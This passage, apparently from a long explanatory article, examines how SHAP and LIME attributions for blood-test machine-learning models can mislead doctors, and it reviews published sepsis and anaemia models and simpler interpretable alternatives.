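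The same paper describes the conditional version as standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional version. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is a third version, though it would also give haematocrit zero here because no tree splits on it. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP" on a chart whether an unused marker could have received credit.

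Doctors could reasonably want either version. Interventional values suit the question of what the model relies on, and conditional values come closer to answering which of a patient's results point to the disease. But even a conditional contribution doesn't show that a test is worth ordering. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which one input influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third affects the outcome directly. The first two add nothing once the third is known, yet they can still have positive Shapley values.

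A simple solution for haemoglobin and haematocrit is to treat them as a single item. One bar for the pair would show 20 points under both conventions.

### The comparison group

Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk for every mg/dL of creatinine, and a patient has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. Creatinine's interventional contribution is 10 × (1.2 − 1.5) = −3 points if the baseline is hospital inpatients, who average 1.5, and 10 × (1.2 − 0.9) = +3 points if the baseline is healthy people, who average 0.9. A chart of the contributions starts 6 points lower with the healthy baseline, so both charts end at the same prediction, and both are arithmetically correct.

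A doctor who thinks in reference intervals sees a creatinine of 1.2 as a little high, so a blue bar next to it looks like either reassurance or a mistake. The bar only means that the creatinine is lower than the average inpatient's. This mismatch is larger when everyone in the data is very ill. If CRP averages 15 mg/dL among a model's intensive-care patients, a patient with 10 gets a bar showing a reduction in predicted risk, although 10 is about ten times the healthy limit.

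Developers can make this worse without noticing. Sepsis is uncommon even in hospital, so they often train on a sample in which half the patients have it. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) did this in *S-LIME* by discarding most of the patients without sepsis. If that sample also serves as the baseline for SHAP, the chart starts from a risk of about 50% and compares each patient with a group in which sepsis is much more common than on a real ward.

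A better baseline depends on what the doctor wants to know. Using healthy people of the same age and sex would make the bars agree with reference intervals, and using the patient's own earlier results would show what has changed. Both require software that accepts a chosen set of comparison results, which rules out the path-dependent calculation. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as one of five choices that define an attribution, and they want studies to report it alongside the results.

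### Height and slope

Even with the right baseline and independent markers, a doctor may misread a bar, because it doesn't show whether raising the marker would raise or lower the predicted risk. Suppose a model's risk curve for potassium is U-shaped, with the lowest predicted risk at 4.2 mmol/L and a risk of 20% at both 3.0 and 5.8. If the average prediction is 10% and potassium doesn't interact with anything else, patients at 3.0 and 5.8 both have a potassium contribution of +10 percentage points. Yet raising potassium would lower the first patient's predicted risk and raise the second's.

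Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The contributions obey the efficiency rule described earlier. In a model that sums a separate function of each input, an input's contribution also depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions.
- Some of the baseline patients have values of the marker outside the range that the user is asking about.
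- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the patient and to follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

The proof uses two models, one in which the score rises with potassium near the patient's value and one in which it falls. It then changes each curve only further from that value, which shifts the average over the baseline patients, until potassium's contribution equals the same chosen number in both models. The models still behave in opposite ways near the patient's value, so any rule that infers this behavior from the contribution must be wrong about one of them.

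Therefore, no one can reliably tell from a marker's contribution whether raising the marker would raise or lower the score, or whether small changes in it affect the score at all. In the worst case, a rule such as "a positive bar means that more is worse" has a specificity no higher than one minus its sensitivity, which is no better than random guessing.

The theorem is about the worst model of a given type, so it doesn't give an error rate for the models hospitals train. Bilodeau and colleagues partly addressed this. They proved that for one simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded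 how each network responded. SHAP predicted these responses about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the case, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but often failed too.

These experiments included no blood panels or boosted-tree models. A boosted-tree model's output changes in steps, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, and the paper leaves conditional SHAP values to future work. But the potassium example doesn't depend on the theorem, because a boosted-tree model can easily learn a U-shaped curve.

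Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reply that SHAP values shouldn't be judged by tests of this kind, because a SHAP value is the height of a curve at one point and doesn't show the curve's slope. A contribution of zero likewise doesn't mean that the model ignores the marker, because the curve may be crossing its average there. They show that the whole curve, with the contribution computed at every value of the marker, does answer Bilodeau and colleagues' questions, provided that the model has no interactions. This limits the objection, but the objection still applies to a waterfall plot, which shows only one point on each marker's curve.

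They consider interactions SHAP's true weakness, including the kind that arises when two markers carry overlapping information. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive curve model on the same data. If it matches the black box's accuracy or can reproduce its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. Reproducing the predictions seems the safer test, because two models can be equally accurate and work differently.

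Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and testing it directly on the model. To learn whether a lower CRP would lower a patient's score, one can keep the other results fixed and run the model with a range of CRP values. For one marker, this takes a few dozen runs. For ten inputs together, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. Correlated markers still have to be changed together. If haemoglobin is lowered without also lowering haematocrit, the model will be scoring an impossible patient.

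### Agreement and stability

Researchers have also measured how much contributions depend on the method, the run and the training of the model. *Explaining multivariate molecular diagnostic tests via Shapley values* (Roder, Maguire and colleagues, 2021) examines VeriStrat, a commercial blood test that sorts people with lung cancer into those likely to do better ("Good") and worse ("Poor"). The test takes eight measurements from a mass spectrum of the sample, finds the seven most similar of 26 reference samples, and assigns the label that most of those seven have. Eight measurements have only 256 possible subsets, so the researchers could build a classifier for every subset and calculate exact Shapley values for 256 patients. All of the researchers worked for the company that makes the test.

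With the two results coded as +1 and −1, an equal share for each measurement is 0.125. In 39% of the Good results and 19% of the Poor ones, the exact values were all equal, because any measurement alone would have led to the same verdict. Kernel SHAP instead gave nearly all the credit to two measurements. Its mean squared error was 0.0455, or a typical error of about 0.21 per measurement. Two versions that allow for correlations reduced the typical error to about 0.16, which is still more than an equal share. The measurements were strongly correlated, one pair at 0.996, and several came from forms of the same inflammatory protein.

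Part of the gap between the "exact" values and the SHAP values comes from a difference in definition. Roder and colleagues rebuilt the classifier for each subset of measurements, which shows what a classifier could do with only those measurements. SHAP keeps the finished classifier and fills in the missing values, which estimates what that classifier does on average when it lacks the other measurements. The gap is still a warning about small training sets, because 26 samples are very few from which to learn how eight measurements vary together.

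LIME did no better. Most altered copies of a typical patient's data got the same classification as the original, so a local model had nothing to learn from. Roder and colleagues had to widen the neighbourhood until it was no longer local, and the explanations then hardly differed between patients.

LIME can also give different explanations of the same prediction, because it makes its altered copies at random. Zhou and colleagues measured this on their sepsis model, a neural network built from the records of 15,309 intensive-care patients. The network used 25 vital signs, laboratory values and patient details for each of 24 hours, or 600 inputs. They ran LIME 20 times for each of two patients and compared the lists of the top five inputs. They scored agreement as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of five that share two inputs score 2/8, or 0.25.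 The average score was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for the other. Even the most important input usually changed between runs.

LIME builds its list by adding one input at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with the part of the prediction still unexplained. Zhou and colleagues' remedy, S-LIME, tests at each step whether the leading candidate is far enough ahead of the runner-up to be chosen again with fresh copies. If not, it makes more copies and starts over. Half the lead requires four times as many copies. With up to 100,000 copies instead of 1,000, agreement on the top five rose to 1.0 and 0.78. The list is more repeatable but not necessarily right, and they caution that a short weighted sum may describe such a network poorly.

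TreeSHAP gives the same numbers each time it is run on a given model, but they may change when the developer retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when markers are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally accurate models may rely on different markers from a correlated pair, so a ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about at least one of them. The only way to avoid this is to report the two markers as tied, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

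In one study, researchers trained 50 boosted-tree models on a public breast-cancer dataset of cell measurements, using different random seeds. Two measures of cell size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the SHAP ranking in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, correlated at 0.82, swapped in only 2% because one measure was clearly more important, so correlation alone didn't cause the swaps. Across 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. Retraining also caused far more instability than sampling noise. When the researchers recalculated Kernel SHAP for one fixed neural network with different background cases, 11% of input pairs were unstable, compared with 87% when they retrained the network.

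Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging contributions over at least 25 models and reporting correlated inputs as a group. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models brought the rate of swaps below 1%. For the two measures of cell size, the rate was still 30% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50, probably because there were only 50 models to choose from. If a hospital runs a single model, an average over 25 also doesn't describe the one that produced the patient's score. Grouping avoids this problem and seems the better remedy for a blood panel.

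Different methods also disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The diabetes study described earlier found even less agreement. Sarpong and Commey say it is usually a mistake to ask which method is correct, because each measures something different. That is a fair point about disagreements between SHAP and LIME, but not about disagreements between two runs of LIME, which are meant to measure the same thing.

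### Lowering the marker need not lower the risk

CRP's contribution to the score does not establish that lowering CRP would lower the patient's risk of sepsis. This is true even if the contribution is stable, the baseline suits the doctor, and reruns of the model confirm that the score rises steeply with CRP around the patient's value. A drug that only stopped the liver from making CRP would lower the score but leave the infection untouched.

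The word "interventional" can be confusing here because the software intervenes on the model's input, substituting one number for another. That was enough for the loan applicants in Chen and colleagues' test because a bank acts on the score, but a patient needs the disease itself to change.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, waist circumference and systolic blood pressure. In this model, higher blood pressure lowered the predicted risk. The SHAP values described the model correctly, but reading them causally would wrongly suggest that patients should raise their blood pressure. In the 20-year mortality model described earlier, high blood pressure raised the predicted risk. One possible explanation for the reversal is that serious illness can lower blood pressure, so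 a low reading marks people who are already unwell. Treatment can produce similar reversals in hospital data.

Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and studies rarely state those assumptions. Some researchers build such assumptions into the calculation. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) compares ordinary Shapley values with asymmetric ones, which add variables only in orders that fit a known causal structure. If poor kidney function raises urea, for instance, kidney function is always added before urea and gets the credit for whatever urea only passes on from it. The structure has to come from medical knowledge or experiments, because it can't be derived from the calculation.

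Roder and colleagues likewise say that Shapley values explain how VeriStrat turns measurements into a result, but that finding the biology behind the result takes laboratory work. They do think contributions can help researchers choose what to study, since patients who receive the same result through different patterns of contributions may have different disease mechanisms.

### The case for using contributions anyway

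Most of these objections apply to conclusions about the patient. There is a good case for using attribution to debug a model, because the developer wants to learn about the model itself. Chen and colleagues consider interventional values the best choice for most applications because the aim is usually to explain the model. These values are exactly zero for any input the model ignores, so a non-zero value, if calculated without sampling error, proves that the model uses the input somewhere. For example, if the hour of the blood draw contributes heavily to a sepsis score, the developer has a reason to investigate.

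A contribution of zero for a single patient doesn't show that an input doesn't matter, because the patient's value may happen to lie where the input's curve crosses its average. Enouen and Liu therefore suggest first looking at how much the input's contribution varies across all patients.

Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional values to check whether a model depends indirectly on a characteristic that its developers deliberately excluded. When they left body mass index out of their mortality model, the index still received conditional credit, because waist circumference and the other inputs carry much of the same information. Similarly, a blood-test model trained without the patient's sex could still infer it from haemoglobin. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis might reveal the same thing.

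The impossibility theorems show that a marker's contribution can't settle how the model behaves on inputs close to a patient's, but they don't rule out using contributions to decide what to test. A developer who sees a surprising contribution can change that marker's value, rerun the model and see whether the score moves. A doctor on the ward usually can't do this, because they have only the chart of contributions.

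## What published studies of blood-test models report

In most studies of blood-test models, researchers take past patients' results from hospital records, train several algorithms on them, and compare the algorithms by AUROC. They then compute SHAP values for the best one and discuss its top markers in light of earlier research on the disease. A South Korean study, *Development of a machine learning–based sepsis prediction model for real-world clinical settings*, reports an AUROC of 0.95 and describes several of the model's major predictors, including bilirubin, creatinine and two measures of platelet size, as "generally consistent" with earlier sepsis research.

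Most studies of sepsis prediction use past records, according to *Explainable AI in Sepsis Prediction Faces Biomarker Gap*, a trade-press summary of a review. The summary also reports that hospital workflows and record-keeping can bias such studies, and that few teams share their code.

Agreement with earlier research is stronger evidence that a model's pattern is medically sound if the researchers named the markers they expected before seeing the model's ranking, if someone outside the team judged whether the pattern was plausible, and if the ranking held when they retrained the model or used data from another hospital.

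### The Leipzig sepsis classifier

In one of the largest studies, *Applying Machine Learning to Blood Count Data Predicts Sepsis with ICU Admission*, Steinbach, Ahrens and colleagues (2024) trained a boosted-tree model to predict sepsis that leads to intensive care. The model uses only age, sex and five values from the complete blood count: haemoglobin, platelets, red cells, white cells and the average volume of a red cell. Ahrens, Steinbach and colleagues (2022) had described it in more detail in a preprint of the same title.

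The team trained the model on older records from Leipzig University Hospital. They tested it on newer Leipzig records, records from Greifswald in northern Germany, and MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston hospital.

| Dataset | Blood counts without sepsis | Blood counts with sepsis | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, 2014–2019 (training) | 1,013,548 | 1,526 | |
| Leipzig, 2020–2021 | 365,794 | 490 | 0.872 (0.857–0.887) |
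| Greifswald, 2015–2020 | 437,629 | 448 | 0.805 (0.787–0.824) |
| Boston, 2008–2019 | 2,508,954 | 2,638 | 0.845 (0.837–0.852) |

All the blood counts came from adults on ordinary wards or in outpatient clinics. The team identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and included only admissions to medical intensive care, because surgery itself causes inflammation. The positive examples were blood counts from the last six hours before the patient entered intensive care. Earlier counts from the same patients served as negative examples, and the team gave them ten times the usual representation in training so that the model would respond to the onset of sepsis and not just to patients prone to it.

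This worked only in part. The AUROC was 0.848 for counts taken 6 to 12 hours before intensive care and 0.799 for those taken one to two days before, but it was still 0.721 for counts taken at least 28 days before, when few of those patients can have been developing sepsis. The model was probably detecting age and chronic illness, which Ahrens and colleagues call baseline risk. In the training data, the median age was 67 for patients with sepsis and 57 for those without. Ahrens and colleagues warn that a model that relies heavily on baseline risk will raise alarms at the wrong time, until doctors stop taking them seriously.

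Sepsis is so rare on ordinary wards that most alarms are false. At a cut-off that catches half the sepsis cases, about one alarm in 73 was correct in Leipzig, one in 128 in Boston and one in 263 in Greifswald. The seemingly small drop in AUROC, from 0.872 to 0.805, went with more than three times as many false alarms for every correct one. In the Leipzig emergency department, where sepsis was more common, about one alarm in 19 was correct. The team also read the files of 75 patients whose alarms had been counted as false, and found that some did need a doctor's attention. Four had sepsis in their discharge letter but no code for it, and 40 had an infection with symptoms.

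The established procalcitonin test, which measures a protein that rises in bacterial infection, had an AUROC of 0.790 on its own among patients whose doctors had ordered it. A version of the model that combined procalcitonin with the blood count reached 0.857.

The researchers ranked the inputs by how much each one's splits improved the model's fit during training, rather than by SHAP values. White cell count ranked first. Sex was the only input without relevant importance, but this measure tends to underrate inputs with only two possible values. The researchers also took a typical patient from each of six groups, varied the white cell and platelet counts across the clinical range, and plotted the model's scores as heat maps.

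### Later work on the same data

Walke, Steinbach and colleagues (2025), in *Edges are all you need*, trained other algorithms on the Leipzig data. Several performed almost equally well on the newer Leipzig records, where XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.864, a random forest 0.870 and a neural network 0.881. To compare what the models had learned, the team moved one input at a time through 100 values, from its 5th to its 95th percentile, and recorded the average prediction at each. They measured an input's importance by how much that average varied.

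White cells ranked as the most important marker in six of the eight models compared. The four tree-based models relied mainly on white cells, and haemoglobin and red cells had little effect on their predictions. The other four, which included the neural network and logistic regression, predicted more sepsis when haemoglobin was low. A doctor who asked whether anaemia contributed to a patient's score would therefore get a different answer depending on which of two similarly accurate models the hospital used.

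The models also differed in how they treated white cell counts, which can be either very low or very high during inflammation. *A machine learning-derived, blood count based algorithm improves prediction of sepsis*, a poster on the Leipzig model by Steinbach, Ahrens and colleagues, reports that tree-based models tended to flag both extremes, while logistic regression missed this pattern. Here the researchers had a medical reason to prefer the tree-based models' behaviour. The poster's importance scores are harder to interpret because they rest on 128 million synthetic blood counts, which combine 20 values of each numerical input with every value of the other inputs. Many of those combinations can't occur in a living patient.

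Odd results can easily go unnoticed. For example, Walke and colleagues report that predicted sepsis risk rose with the red cell count, even though patients with sepsis in the Leipzig training data had fewer red cells than the others (medians of 3.9 and 4.2 trillion per litre). The likely reason is that their method raises the red cell count without raising haemoglobin. They acknowledge that treating the inputs as independent may distort the results, and give these two markers as their example.

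The same paper contains a clear case of a dataset artefact. The team linked each patient's blood counts into a series, so that a network classifying one count could also use the others. With links only from earlier counts, the AUROC was 0.873, and giving the network each count's position in the series raised it to 0.890. With links from later counts instead, the AUROC was 0.950.

About two thirds of the sepsis cases had only one blood count. In 92% of the rest, the sepsis count was the last in the series, probably because the dataset leaves out counts taken in intensive care. A count with no later count was therefore more likely to be a sepsis count, whatever its values. Walke and colleagues identify this bias and say that a network using later counts is suitable only for reviewing finished cases.

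External validation did not reveal the problem. The AUROC in Greifswald was 0.948, almost as high as in Leipzig, because the Greifswald records had been selected the same way and had the same flaw. A chart of contributions would not have revealed it either, because the version of the network without position numbers received only age, sex and blood values, so the chart would have had no bar for "last in the series".

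University of Leipzig Medical Center's *When every hour counts* (2024), a press release about the Leipzig model, announced that early detection of sepsis was already possible with basic blood tests. The preprint had promised a prospective evaluation within AMPEL, the hospital's decision-support system, but the medical center's *Sepsis* page lists the sepsis module's status as "Development". In JALM Talk's *SBC-SHAP* (2025), Walke described a web tool that he and his colleagues have since built, which takes the same five blood values and displays SHAP contributions.

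### Monocytes in Italy, CRP in China

Campagner, Agnello and colleagues, in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), studied 5,344 patients in six groups from Italian emergency departments and intensive care units. Their models used 19 inputs, including monocyte distribution width, a measure of how much monocytes (a type of white cell) vary in size. The US Food and Drug Administration had already approved this measure as an early indicator of sepsis in adults in emergency departments, but only one manufacturer's analysers report it.

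The team trained five kinds of model on patients from an emergency department in Palermo. On patients held back from the same department, the AUROCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, and XGBoost had the highest. In the other groups, they ranged from 0.75 to 0.95. The Palermo department had 83 sepsis cases among 1,809 patients, so the held-back quarter contained about 21 cases. A few different patients could have changed the AUROCs there noticeably.

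Monocyte distribution width was the most predictive input in all five models, followed by CRP. With help from clinical experts, the team condensed a decision tree into a short rule. It predicts sepsis if the width is above 24.1 and rules it out if the width is at most 20.5. For widths above 20.5 and up to 24.1, it rules sepsis out if neutrophils (the most common white cells) are at most 8.6 billion per litre, and otherwise makes no prediction. On the held-back patients, 65% of the rule's sepsis predictions were correct, against 60% for XGBoost, a difference too small to matter with so few cases.

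The analyser at an orthopaedic hospital in Milan didn't measure the leading marker, so the researchers estimated its values from the other results. A much smaller share of the models' alarms was then correct. This is consistent with the marker's top ranking, but the Milan group had only six sepsis cases among 100 patients, too few to show how much of the decline came from the missing marker.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable machine learning model using routine clinical indicators*, built a model for children with infections. They trained it on 432 children in Fujian, 113 of whom had sepsis, and tested it on 352 from an intensive-care database in Zhejiang, 141 of whom had sepsis. They started with 65 candidate inputs and kept the 12 that passed three statistical filters in the Fujian data. Among eight algorithms, a random forest had the highest AUROC in Zhejiang, 0.887.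 The Zhejiang data were not a fully independent test, as they acknowledge, because they had used accuracy on those data to choose the models' settings.

According to SHAP, CRP contributed most, followed by procalcitonin, alanine aminotransferase (a liver enzyme) and white cells. This list would not surprise a doctor, but in the Zhejiang data, neither white cell counts (P = 0.556) nor neutrophil counts differed detectably between children with and without sepsis. Li and colleagues reply that comparing groups and measuring contributions within a model measure different things. This is true, since a marker can matter in combination with others. It remains unclear whether white cells made the model more accurate in Zhejiang, which permutation importance could have shown.

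### Anaemia models and the definition of anaemia

*Detection of anemic condition in patients from clinical markers* (2024) is the smallest of these studies but applied the most explanation methods (SHAP, LIME, Eli5 and QLattice). It used 364 samples and 12 blood attributes, and its six algorithms were between 95% and 98% accurate. One percentage point is fewer than four of the 364 samples, so the differences in accuracy are weak evidence of which algorithm is best. The abstract doesn't report which markers most influenced the predictions or whether the four methods agreed. Agreement wouldn't have shown that the model's pattern was medically sound, because all four methods describe the same model.

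High accuracy is also less impressive for anaemia than for sepsis. Doctors diagnose anaemia from low haemoglobin, so a model that receives haemoglobin can do well by relearning the definition. Researchers call this label circularity. It means that a chart of the markers driving the model's predictions will almost inevitably look medically plausible.

*Differential diagnosis of iron deficiency anemia from aplastic anemia using machine learning* has a related problem. SHAP ranked the platelet count first, with low values pointing to aplastic anaemia, a disease in which the bone marrow makes too few blood cells of all kinds, including platelets. This is medically correct, but doctors use a low platelet count to help recognise the disease. In its description of the plot, the paper also lists platelet distribution width, which measures how much platelets vary in size, as raised in aplastic anaemia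 and then, in the next sentence, as raised in iron deficiency. The plot compares only these two groups, so it can't show both.

### Predictions made beforehand

None of the three sepsis studies set out a ranking in advance, with directions, and then checked the model against it.

| Study | Expected markers named first? | Independent judgement of plausibility? | Ranking tested again? |
|---|---|---|---|
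| Steinbach and colleagues | Inputs chosen on medical grounds, but no order or direction predicted | None reported | 20 reruns with different random seeds, reporting AUROC only |
| Campagner and colleagues | Yes for monocyte distribution width | Clinical experts helped write the rule, but no outside panel rated the pattern | First in all five models; importance shown for Palermo only |
| Li and colleagues | No, statistical filters chose the inputs | None reported | One ranking, with no comparison between hospitals |

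Campagner and colleagues come closest to testing a marker ranking against a prior expectation. They designed their study around monocyte distribution width, and it ranked first as expected, though the results could have shown otherwise. They did not test the lower-ranked markers in this way.

Across 20 reruns of the Leipzig model, the AUROC on the newer Leipzig records stayed between 0.872 and 0.877. This doesn't imply that the ranking of markers was stable, because Walke and colleagues found that models with similar AUROCs relied on different markers. The finding that white cells rank first is better supported, since it held across most changes of algorithm, though always on the same patients.

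Researchers who already have data from a second hospital can easily check a ranking of markers there by running the finished model on the new patients and computing the contributions again. If they adapt the model to the new hospital first, a change in the ranking is harder to interpret, because it could come from the different patients or the different model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*, for example, trained models on a US intensive-care dataset and then adjusted them with records from a hospital in Shanghai.

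### Why agreement found afterwards is weak evidence

Almost any inflammatory marker has some published link to almost any acute illness. In *Explainable artificial intelligence approaches for COVID-19 prognosis prediction using clinical markers*, the most important markers of severe disease included CRP, lactate dehydrogenase, lymphocytes, albumin and ferritin. A sepsis researcher could have defended each of these as a marker of sepsis. Li and colleagues' list of CRP, procalcitonin, a liver enzyme and white cells would also have looked reasonable in a paper on severe pneumonia or pancreatitis. A chart of important markers that fits several diseases equally well is weak evidence that the model has learned a particular one.

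Researchers also choose which markers to discuss. If only half of the markers in a hospital's database had a published link to sepsis, ten drawn at random would still include at least three linked ones about 95% of the time, enough for a paragraph on consistency with the literature. The real share is probably higher, since doctors order these tests because they reflect illness. The COVID-19 paper's list begins with basophils, a rare type of white cell and a much less familiar marker of severity than CRP. The same chart would have seemed more conventional if the discussion had started with CRP.

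Statistical filtering makes agreement with medical knowledge even more likely. Li and colleagues kept only inputs associated with sepsis in their training data, so every marker on their chart had passed that test before SHAP ranked it. They then grouped all 12 under medical headings, writing that red cell measures "may reflect" changes that come with critical illness and that potassium reflects electrolyte balance. Each link is reasonable, but it's hard to think of a blood marker that wouldn't fit under some medical heading. To their credit, they describe the patterns as hypotheses, not evidence of mechanisms.

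An effect may have a plausible medical explanation whichever direction it takes. Li and colleagues calculated an index, not included in their final 12, that multiplies platelets by neutrophils and divides by lymphocytes. It was higher in children with sepsis than in the others in Fujian, but lower in Zhejiang. Both results fit textbook accounts, because inflammation raises neutrophils and severe sepsis uses up platelets. A researcher with data from only one of the two hospitals could have explained either result convincingly.

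These studies also don't report how many charts the researchers looked at before choosing one. If a marker that makes no medical sense ranks first, the team may fix a data error, drop the marker or switch to another algorithm. All three can be good practice, but the team has then screened the published chart for plausibility without the reader knowing, so its plausibility can't count as independent confirmation.

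### What familiar markers can rule out

A list of familiar markers still helps rule out some gross errors. If a programmer had swapped the labels for sepsis and no sepsis, high CRP would lower the predicted risk. If the model relied on a patient number or ward name included in its inputs, that input would probably appear near the top. A chart with CRP at the top, and higher values raising the risk, is evidence against such mistakes, and a doctor can read it in a few seconds.

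This check is more informative when a model fails it. Suppose that half of all sepsis models are sound, and that an inflammatory marker ranks first on the chart for 95% of sound models and 80% of flawed ones. These numbers are invented, but they reflect how common such markers are in the data. Seeing an inflammatory marker in first place then raises the probability that the model is sound from 50% to only 54%, while seeing something else there lowers it to 20%.

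Unexpected predictors deserve more attention than they usually get. *Development and validation of a machine learning-based prediction model for anemia risk* covers patients with lung cancer who receive platinum-based chemotherapy. As expected, its SHAP plot links low albumin to a higher predicted risk of anaemia, but it also links outpatient admission to a higher risk and older age to a lower one. Older patients may have received gentler chemotherapy, and the hospitals may have tested outpatients mainly when they looked unwell. Treatment and testing records could show whether either explanation is right, and whether the model would still work in a hospital that treats or tests its patients differently.

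## Models simple enough to read, and one that was tried in other hospitals

Developers can give doctors a model short enough to read in full, instead of building a complex one and explaining it afterwards. It could be a tree with three questions, a rule like the Italian team's for monocyte distribution width, a formula, or a set of curves. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions call for such models. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that an explanation of an opaque model is always approximate and may not reflect how the model reached its prediction. Even after reading a whole model, though, a doctor may not know whether its cut-offs suit the patients on the ward.

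### One curve per marker

An additive curve model gives each marker its own risk curve and adds up the heights:

log-odds of disease = b + f₁(marker 1) + f₂(marker 2) + …

Here b is a starting value and each f is a curve learned from the data. Logistic regression, the classic medical risk model, has the same form but normally allows only straight lines.

The best-known additive curve model, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves from boosted trees, each of which can use only one marker. Training cycles through the markers many times, and the software then adds together the trees for each marker. All the CRP trees, for example, depend only on the CRP value, so they add up to a single stepped curve.

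An invented sepsis model with three markers could have these curves:

| Marker | Height of the curve, in log-odds | Patient's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP (mg/dL) | below 1: −0.6; 1 to 5: 0; 5 to 15: +0.7; above 15: +1.2 | 18 | +1.2 |
| White cells (thousand per microlitre) | below 4: +0.8; 4 to 11: −0.3; 11 to 20: +0.5; above 20: +0.9 | 3 | +0.8 |
| Platelets (thousand per microlitre) | below 100: +0.9; 100 to 150: +0.3; above 150: −0.1 | 120 | +0.3 |

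Adding the starting value of −2.94 brings this patient's total to −0.64, which is a risk of 35%. The doctor can also see what the model would predict for other values, which a waterfall plot doesn't show. If CRP were 10, its curve would give +0.7 instead of +1.2, and the risk would be 24%. If CRP stayed at 18 but the white cell count were 8, the risk would be 15%. The curves also show that the model predicts a higher risk for both very low and very high white cell counts.

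For a model like this, each interventional SHAP value in log-odds is the height of the corresponding curve at the patient's value minus that curve's average height among the baseline patients. A SHAP chart therefore adds no information beyond what the curves show.

The drawback is that two markers can't modify each other's effects unless the developers add a term for the pair. The doctor reads that term as a coloured grid instead of a curve. A few grids are manageable, but a model with fifty of them is hardly easier to read than boosted trees.

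Correlated markers are a problem here too. Training can divide an effect between haemoglobin and haematocrit in many ways that give nearly the same predictions, so neither curve means much without the other. The ends of a curve may also be based on only a few patients. The curves also reproduce any artefacts in the data, which researchers have sometimes spotted and edited out.

### A formula from five tests

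Meirman, Rokach and colleagues (2026), in *COMBIO*, reduce a model much further, to a single product of two to four blood values. They set aside 30% of the patients for the final evaluation and train boosted trees on most of the rest. On the others, the validation patients, they compute SHAP values and keep the five blood tests with the largest average contributions. To avoid circularity, they exclude any test that defines the outcome. If a test's contributions consistently rise or fall with its value, they also fix its direction in the formula.

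A computer then tries every formula in which each of the five tests has an exponent of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 and two to four of the exponents are not zero. There are at most 2,080 such formulas, and only 200 if all five directions are fixed. The formula with the highest AUROC on the validation patients wins, and it stays fixed from then on. For death in hospital, the winner was:

C = urea nitrogen × glucose × (red cell distribution width)² / albumin²

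The fifth candidate, the white cell count, got an exponent of zero and dropped out.

The effect of each marker is easy to see from this formula. Doubling urea nitrogen doubles C, and halving albumin quadruples it, whatever the other values are. A patient with a urea nitrogen of 40 mg/dL, a glucose of 150 mg/dL, a red cell distribution width of 16% and an albumin of 2.5 g/dL has a C of 245,760, compared with about 15,800 for someone with values of 15, 100, 13 and 4.0. A further equation is needed to convert C to a risk. That equation depends on the units, so a laboratory that reports urea in mmol/L would get the same ranking of patients but the wrong risks.

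Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so the formula is a logistic regression on the logarithms of the values, with the weights restricted to small whole-number ratios. Meirman and colleagues say this plainly and claim compactness, not extra accuracy. They tested the method on three outcomes from a US health survey, one Indian liver dataset, and two outcomes from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital dataset:

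| Outcome | Formula | AUROC, formula | AUROC, logistic regression on the five tests | AUROC, full XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron overload | GGT × bilirubin × (red cell volume)² | 0.846 | 0.860 | 0.816 |
| Death within five years | urea nitrogen × (red cell distribution width)² × glucose / platelets | 0.769 | 0.777 | 0.879 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | triglycerides² × GGT × CRP / albumin² | 0.771 | 0.748 | 0.853 |
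| Liver disease | (alkaline phosphatase)² × (total bilirubin)² × ALT² / direct bilirubin | 0.755 | 0.782 | 0.698 |
| Death in hospital | urea nitrogen × glucose × (red cell distribution width)² / albumin² | 0.773 | 0.787 | 0.848 |
| Sepsis | 1 / (lymphocyte % × albumin² × haemoglobin) | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.840 |

GGT and ALT are liver enzymes. In every row, the formula's AUROC is within 0.03 of that of logistic regression on the same five tests, so rounding the weights and dropping one or more tests has little effect on AUROC. But five-test logistic regression is already a readable model. The gap to XGBoost is wider in four of the six rows. XGBoost also had more inputs, including age in every row except the liver one. Age alone could explain much of its lead in predicting death within five years.

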